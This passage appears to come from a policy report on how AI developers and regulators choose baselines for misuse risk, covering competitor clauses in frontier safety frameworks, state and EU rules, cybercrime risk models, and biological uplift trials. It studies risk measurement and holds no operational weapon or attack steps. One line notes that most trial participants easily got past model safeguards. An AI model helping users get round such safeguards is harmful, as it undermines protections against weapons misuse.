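| What the other developer has done | Developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world |
| Proof | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | No standard stated |
| Added risk | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | Anthropic expects its own contribution to be small |
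| Public statement | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own |
| Remaining safeguards | More protective than the other developer's, with information to support this | No minimum stated |
| Government | No condition | Anthropic must invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter in most respects. Anthropic could have acted before a rival crossed any threshold, and did not have to remain safer than that rival. But Anthropic did have to press for regulation that would reduce the total risk, which OpenAI's conditions do not require.

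OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would let it weaken its safeguards considerably. If a rival's filters stop 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still keep the promise. If the rival's model is open-weight and anyone can remove its safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and meeting it depends on whether attackers would really use the other model.

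It may also be difficult to confirm rigorously that a model has passed a threshold. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Published test results for a rival's closed model may be incomplete or use different methods, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards.

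The duty to make a public statement increases the company's legal risk, because the statement would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Williams and colleagues note that a developer that recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them would find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives a developer some reason not to use the clause, apart from any concern about safety.

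### Whether the clauses survive

OpenAI's clause does not appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has presented as its framework for regulators. Under that document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce them enough. But the document leaves the Preparedness Framework in force and does not withdraw the clause. OpenAI would therefore have to satisfy both frameworks, and could relax a safeguard under the older one only if the remaining risk stayed acceptable under the newer one.

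Anthropic removed its footnote in version 3.0, but the policy still uses marginal reasoning. Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It now thinks that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace of AI development. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

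GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's unilateral commitments include at least its "ASL-3" protections at the chemical and biological weapons thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those classifiers, and security for the model's weights. The present text is firmer than the old clause, which would have let the company lower its required safeguards in this area.

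Above the minimum, the policy is more flexible than before. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Because it hasn't promised to meet the higher standard alone, it no longer needs an exception for reckless competitors to fall short of it.

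When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, and believes the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high, it must publish more of its reasoning in its regular risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

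Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" could limit the argument to risks from models with published weights, since the owner of a closed model can still withdraw or protect it. But the policy doesn't define the word, and the comparison it requires covers "relevant competitors" in general.

Other commitments in the policy use comparisons with competitors to raise standards. If all the developers of highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying its own work if necessary. If it has a significant lead, it must also delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. "Highly capable" is defined by a threshold for automating AI research, so a model can be dangerous in biology without triggering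 either commitment.

### Google's risk acceptance rule

Google has no separate competitor clause, but its ordinary procedure serves a similar purpose. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and later versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors in the first version. In the second, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept other references to rival models.

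Under the April 2026 version, Google may release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often related harms have occurred, and the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google gives the example that if other models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing its model probably adds little risk.

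Google treats the comparison with a rival as one consideration among several, whereas at OpenAI it triggers a special procedure. Google's acceptance rule does not require the company to rigorously confirm the rival's capabilities, announce that it has relied on the comparison, or remain safer than the rival. An outsider might therefore find it harder to tell when a competitor's weak safeguards had influenced a Google release.

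Google applies a similar rule to the protection of model weights. It may accept security below the recommended level if other developers protect models with similar capabilities no better. This makes sense when an equivalent model is already openly published, since a thief would gain little by stealing Google's. It makes less sense when the similar models are closed, because if several companies each protect their weights only as well as the others do, all of them may remain vulnerable to the same attacker.

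### Public information in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses the baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such contributions include expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

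The definition leaves out risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exception covers a passage that a model repeats from a published textbook, but not information whose only other source is an open-weight chatbot, even one that anyone can download for free.

This is close to the internet-only baseline, and new chatbots can't make dangerous information "public", however many are released. But a chatbot's answer can still end up on an ordinary web page, which the literal wording treats as a source other than a foundation model even though AI wrote it. The exception could therefore grow as AI-written material spreads across the web, the same problem that affects the control group in a trial.

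Much also depends on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. For example, a model might take the steps of a dangerous procedure from 30 scientific papers and assemble them into a plan that suits a beginner's equipment. A developer could argue that the exception applies because each fact is public, while a regulator could reply that the useful part is the selection and order, which are not public. The exception also concerns information, so it fits less well when a model corrects a user's mistakes or operates software for them.

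SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their own capability thresholds. It does not set a threshold or require a particular baseline, so a company could still measure uplift against the best open model. The company would then have to explain how a threshold that ignores help available from other AI models can identify risks under the law's definition, which counts that help.

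The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a causal test, based on whether a developer's model had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. "Materially enabled" raises the same question about substitute models as the but-for test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's approach more closely. To the extent that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, a rival chatbot does not count as a public source there either.

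### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code treats comparisons with other models differently for security (protecting a model from theft) and safety (preventing harm from its use). Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code permits comparison with open models for security, but they find its position on safety less clear.

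The security rule exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. This is an explicit open-model baseline that moves with each open release. It is fairly narrow because it affects only the protection of the weights and excludes competitors' closed models, even those with weak security.

The Code describes the relevant weapons risks in terms of significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. OpenAI uses almost the same words in its framework. The description doesn't specify which actors' barriers to consider or the date from which to measure the change, so each developer has to choose its own baseline when it sets its risk tiers.

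The Code does allow a formal comparison with a "safe reference model". If a new model is "similarly safe or safer", its developer may avoid some duties, such as independent outside evaluation. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company need not update a model's report if the model meets this standard. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, although models that were on the market before the Code can also serve as reference models. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

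Under the Code, as under the French rail rule, a system must be more than available to be a valid reference. The Code is more lenient than the French rule because the developer itself usually determines that the risk is acceptable, and because an older model may never have been fully assessed.

The comparison also limits drift, because a new model can qualify as similarly safe only if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. In the earlier example of successive releases, no model crossed the threshold under the open-model baseline. But if the benchmarks reflected the models' growing capabilities, none would count as similarly safe, and each would need its own full assessment.

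## Estimating misuse risk without AI

Analysts have to estimate a baseline such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021", because they can no longer observe attackers who lack modern AI. They start from records of past attacks and use expert judgement where there are too few. A cyber baseline is much easier to check than a biological one, because there are many records of cybercrime and almost no records of biological attacks.

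Ziosi and colleagues found little research that measures or estimates risk from frontier AI. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published two of the exceptions in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cybercrime.

### The expected-harm model

As in the earlier fraud example, expected harm is the number of attempts per year (N) times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) times the average harm per success (h). For one type of attack, AI's contribution is the difference between the case with AI (marked 1) and the case without it (marked 0):

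added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

AI can raise any of the three. SaferAI also splits N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI might draw in new criminals as well as speed up existing ones.

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, steps that must succeed and damage per success.
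3. Estimate all of these values without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, which gives a range for the total harm.

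The fourth and fifth steps are separate because a capability score is only one input to a risk model, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

The cyber study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers favoured attacks that are common in historical records, which gave them data for the baseline but biased the selection towards familiar crimes. For an attack that nobody attempts today, N₀ is zero, and the number of attempts with AI has to be estimated from something other than past frequencies.

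### Where the cyber baseline came from

The SaferAI team drafted the baseline values from government and police data, security companies' reports, press coverage and case studies of past attacks. One cybersecurity expert then reviewed each scenario in full, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

The researchers use "without AI" to mean that any model the attackers have would fail even the easiest benchmark task used in the study. They support this assumption by noting that most of their statistics covered the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

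That evidence is weaker for crimes that rely on deceiving people, such as phishing. Cybench doesn't test whether a model can write a convincing email, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no benchmark for deception. A chatbot that failed every hacking task could still have helped with phishing in 2023 or 2024. If one did, the phishing baseline already includes some help from AI, and the study understates how much AI has added.

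The records also have gaps, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations or never detect them. There are few figures for how often a given kind of attacker succeeds at a given step. In the ransomware scenario that the team used to test its reviewer, the estimates come with warnings that the source material is weak.

For that test, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in the scenario and rewrote the reasons given for them. They told the reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones.

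| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three errors in the right direction, and the researchers concluded that the process worked as planned, at least for cybercrime. But the test involved only one person checking three large errors after a warning, and that person called a 35-point exaggeration only "a little high". Because the estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps, accepting the two inflated figures would have made the estimated chance of a successful attack 2.2 times as high.

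### A ransomware example

One of the nine scenarios concerns criminals who lock small companies out of their files and threaten to publish stolen copies. The attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives these baseline values:

| Factor | Value without AI |
|---|---|
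| Groups of attackers | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$102 million** |

The ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed in 128 of them. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage would more than double to $212 million, of which $110 million would be due to AI. An analyst who looked at any one factor would see an increase of only 20%.

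To estimate the real effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The researchers used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and made a second set of estimates. This scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert.

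The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. One expert gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Nine people examined the effect of AI in this scenario, but only one outside reviewer checked the baseline they started from.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

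In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools might hinder attackers, but part of the reduction came from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

A simple case shows how this can produce a false reduction. The study calculates the mean of an unbounded quantity, such as damage, as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline runs from 5 to 100 and the estimate with AI runs from 8 to 12, both with a most likely value of 10, the mean falls from about 24 to 10 even though the most likely value is the same.

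### The $500 billion anchor

To limit AI's total effect on cybercrime, a regulator would need a figure for all cybercrime, which nine narrow scenarios don't provide. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to estimate it in *Global Cybercrime Damages*. They argue that we need to know how much cybercrime there is before we can decide whether safeguards should become necessary when AI increases it by 10%, doubles it or has some other effect.

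Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They base this on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, and Anterola and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound.

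A 10% increase in cybercrime would cost $50 billion a year at the central estimate, and $10 billion or $100 billion at the two ends of the interval. Two regulators who agree on a 10% limit could therefore still disagree tenfold about how much harm it permits.

Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as their baseline and divide it among ten types of attack. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damages so that the ten amounts would add up to the total, and they say these are not independent findings. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, they assume 500,000 attempts, a 20% success rate and $550,000 in damage per success, which comes to $55 billion a year. That is about 540 times SaferAI's $102 million. Much of the gap comes from SaferAI's narrower scope of ten groups using one kind of attack, but the success rates also differ by a factor of three.

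They then estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it through the company's servers. Nearly three quarters of that would come from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. For phishing that takes over people's accounts, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success. They estimate that AI would add 16 million attempts, which would succeed 12% of the time and cause $19.2 billion in damage.

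This calculation counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose to 12%, the expected harm from the same crime would increase by $35.2 billion. But Anterola and colleagues leave out the benefits of AI for defenders, who may be able to block much of this phishing. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from the common crimes, the $67.9 billion would fall to $43.1 billion.

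### How errors in the baseline affect uplift

Anterola and colleagues calculate AI's contribution from the baseline numbers, so an error in the baseline changes the estimate by the same percentage. The table gives their results for public access and for access limited to vetted users.

| Cybercrime without AI | Added by AI, public access | Added by AI, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.06 billion |
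| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $135.8 billion | $0.63 billion |

The researchers compare these amounts with $1 billion a year. The figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident rather than a year. The amounts for public access exceed $1 billion in every row, so the choice of baseline doesn't change that conclusion. Those for vetted access are below $1 billion in every row, but this result depends heavily on the researchers' own guesses about how well a company can keep criminals out.

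When analysts measure total harm with AI directly and subtract the baseline, a baseline that is too low makes their estimate of AI's contribution too high. Suppose that cybercrime costs $600 billion in a year when attackers use AI, and analysts estimate that it would have cost $500 billion without AI. They attribute $100 billion to AI. If the true baseline was $550 billion, AI added only $50 billion, so a baseline that was 9% too low doubled the estimate. If the analysts had instead assumed that AI adds 20% to the baseline, the same error would have made their estimate too low, at $100 billion instead of $110 billion.

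Subtraction is therefore unreliable when AI's effect is small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. The interval around the $500 billion is $900 billion wide, more than 13 times the effect that Anterola and colleagues estimate.

Their proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on these sums. A model would reach the threshold's lowest level by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed limit on computing, often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while earlier models never did. Because this capability threshold has no baseline, it can't drift, but it also doesn't measure how much harm a model would add.

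### A baseline that is disappearing

The $500 billion may also include some AI-assisted crime. Lukosiute and colleagues set out to estimate the scale of cybercrime "today", and some attackers were already using AI by 2025. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the figure as their "no-AI" baseline, which is too high if it includes any such crime.

Misuse risk without AI becomes harder to estimate as more attackers adopt AI. While few attackers use it, analysts can use ordinary crime statistics as a fair approximation of the baseline. Once most do, those statistics include the effects of AI, and the attackers who still avoid it may be too unusual to serve as a comparison. Victims often can't tell analysts whether an attacker used AI, because an email written with AI may look like any other.

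Analysts can use older records as a fixed baseline, but they would then be attributing every later change to AI, and cybercrime changes a great deal for other reasons. Ransom payments and recovery costs can vary widely from year to year, and criminals change their methods as defences and policing change.

The SaferAI researchers also describe difficulty in checking their own predictions, because AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing too quickly to easily link a change in attacks to a particular level of capability. They recommend recording the capabilities of the best open-weight and closed models at each date, because the two may affect attacks differently. Large errors should still be noticeable. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage as the baseline and yearly damage doesn't visibly rise, there is good reason to revise the model.

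### Attacks without a base rate

Even in cybersecurity, historical records are of little use for the worst cases. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack causing $100 billion in damage, which would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. For self-spreading malicious programs, Halstead and Righetti combined the few historical cases they had, including WannaCry and NotPetya, with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

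Even less data is available for biology than for cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues describe the base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times as effectively zero. The few deliberate attacks on record involved very different attackers, agents and methods, so they don't form a useful sample. Researchers can compare all three terms of the expected-harm formula with observed events in cybersecurity, but in biology they have almost no attempts to count, have never observed the success rate of a complete attack and can only imagine the number of casualties.

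The SaferAI researchers point out that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years. If the yearly chance were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of going 30 years without an attack, so the true yearly chance is probably lower. But if it were 1%, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no attacks in that time, and if it were 0.01%, there would almost always be none. The record is compatible with both 1% and 0.01%, although the expected harm is 100 times greater at 1%.

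Experts therefore have to judge how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to complete each stage if he tried. Their estimates can limit how much uplift a model could provide. If they think a novice would complete a stage 80% of the time without AI, even a perfect assistant could raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter, whereas an estimate of 10% would allow a tenfold increase. New incident data might eventually settle such a disagreement in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues say that biology has no record of outcomes that could confirm the experts' opinions, although discussion can refine them.

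For this reason, they assign no values to the number of biological attacks or the harm per attack, and they set no numerical threshold. They suggest that, if the evidence existed, a threshold might apply when a model at least doubled the estimated chance of a complete attack, with the improvement concentrated in the stages that depend on materials, hands-on skill and delivery. Models already help a great deal with the stages that mainly require information, but this has little effect on the overall chance while the practical stages remain very difficult.

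RAND, Gryphon Scientific and the Nuclear Threat Initiative have asked experts to assess hypothetical biological attacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, no single published exercise yet covers a complete attack, gives a probability for each stage, states its baseline and has been validated across companies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI is in charge of the risk modelling.

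## Trials that compare AI users with internet users

For some stages of an attack, researchers can replace experts' estimates with observations from uplift trials. In these trials, volunteers write a plan, solve biology problems or do harmless laboratory work. Most of the trials concern biology, and many are small.

### The first trials

In an early study from 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues, who review the earlier trials, report no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time.

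OpenAI's 2024 study, by Patwardhan and colleagues, gave 50 experts and 50 students either web access alone or web access plus GPT-4. According to Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4 provided at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. Dubey and colleagues at Meta reported the same for Llama 3 in 2024, after pairs of people spent six hours planning an imagined chemical or biological attack. Although Llama 3 was an open-weight model, the baseline did not include it because it was the model Meta was testing.

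These trials are weak evidence about later models. A comparison of 15 teams could have missed a substantial improvement from using AI, and AI models soon became much better at biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). But that July, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running a new trial.

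### Written plans

Anthropic chose internet users as its control group because it wanted to compare Claude with "the most easily accessible alternative". For many people, a free chatbot is now as accessible as a search engine, so the same reasoning could support a control group that uses AI.

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made critical errors.

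Opus 4 therefore raised the average score by 38 points and Sonnet 4 by 17. If the score counts as a measure of plan quality, only Opus 4 exceeds the Berkeley limit of 25 points. Anthropic mainly used ratios. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and thought an uplift of five times, or a raw uplift of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The ratios were 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, both within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to the limit to rule out a need for stronger safeguards.

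The control group's average of 25% was high enough that no model could have reached Anthropic's upper line. Five times that average is 125%, and 80 points above it is 105%. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control average. An evaluator who fixes a ratio in advance also needs a rule for what to do if the control group does better than expected.

Anthropic reported a harder exercise in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group, averaging 11.6 errors according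 to an unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempts had two critical errors.

If the figure of 11.6 is right, people using Mythos Preview averaged 7.3 fewer errors than internet users. People using Opus 4.6 already averaged five fewer, so the newer model accounts for 2.3 of the reduction. Even that is uncertain, because in an earlier trial ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. Those ten could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With groups this small, chance could also put successive models in the wrong order.

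Anthropic also ran what it calls an uplift trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists planned catastrophic scenarios. All ten had Mythos Preview, so the graders had to judge how much it had helped without seeing plans that similar people had written without it. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

Gupta and colleagues' trial at Amazon was much larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In biology, they compared 49 people who planned with the model from the start with 90 who planned with a search engine. They counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biology results were the least concerning. After the radiological plans met that standard, Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no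 longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

In Amazon's results for at least one field, the model significantly improved one kind of plan (new or revised) and significantly worsened the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

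### Biology problems on a computer

The largest effects come from exercises with right and wrong answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked through eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions to design tasks that required programming, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

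Access to AI raised average accuracy by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it.

The average conceals wide variation. The table shows four of the problem sets, with expert scores where Zhang and colleagues report them.

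| Problem set | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 31.0% |
| DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | – |

On the first two sets, novices with AI scored higher than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models would exceed a 25-point limit on only one of these sets, since one difference is just below 25 and the other just above. They cross the Berkeley halfway-to-expert threshold on both.

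In the long virology task, the researchers strengthened the control group by giving every participant the published paper on which the task was based, so the internet group didn't have to find it. The AI models did not receive the paper and had to look for suitable literature themselves. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper turned a test of finding information into a test of reading comprehension and left AI with less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, which makes the result harder to interpret.

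The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. More skilled users might therefore gain more from the same models. Safeguards made little difference, as about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Laboratory work

The research organisation Active Site has run the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the work of making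 a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them the techniques.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. On one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference was just short of significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

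The AI group did better more consistently on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

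Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Earlier laboratory trials were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which five people had only the internet and another five also had ChatGPT. One more person completed the work in the ChatGPT group than in the internet group. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift.

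### What the control groups had

Active Site's control group was the most strictly separated from AI. Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools on the study's devices and network, including the AI summaries on search pages. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and they had no access to email or messaging.

Those blocks applied only during study hours. People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, a problem drug trials rarely face because patients usually can't buy the experimental drug themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about after-hours use. Active Site prohibited it, but four of the 76 people in the control group admitted in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

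If some of the control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike. When a share *c* of them gets the full benefit:

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

Undetected AI use by the control group makes a model look safer by lowering the measured uplift. If the true uplift were 25 points, four cheaters in a control group of 76 would reduce the measured figure to 23.7. The drop would be smaller if they used AI only occasionally. If a fifth of the group cheated, the figure would fall to 20, and a model that had reached a 25-point limit would appear to be safely under it.

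Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and they recorded all use of the study's own AI platform. They could not rule out that participants used other AI tools, but most of those doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

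Anthropic describes the control group for Mythos Preview as "internet-only" and gives no further detail. Its stated baseline is the tools available in 2023, but people searching the web in 2026 had more to draw on than that, even without chatbots.

Researchers also can't remove what people have already learned from AI. In Active Site's trial, everyone received four hours of general training in using language models before random assignment. The training contained no examples specific to the study, but control participants may already have used chatbots for years, and half of all participants were studying or had studied a biological science. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups for previous experience with AI. That makes the comparison fair, but the control group still doesn't represent people in a world without AI.

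In Zhang and colleagues' trial, ten of the 57 participants switched between having AI and not having it from one task to the next over two months. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability. But anything they learned from an AI model in one task could help them in the next, when they were supposed to be working without it.

None of the internet-only groups had an open-weight model, so the results do not directly show whether a model crosses a threshold like Microsoft's, which counts open-weight models among the tools attackers already have.

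### Which trials could detect a 25-point effect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and on how the researchers measure success. If a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 25% to 50%, a trial needs nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With ten in each group, the chance is about 20% at best.

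The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each group, too few to test for a 25-point effect. Under the usual two-sided test, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant. The groups would have to differ by at least four people, or 80 percentage points. The trial was still useful for trying out the method.

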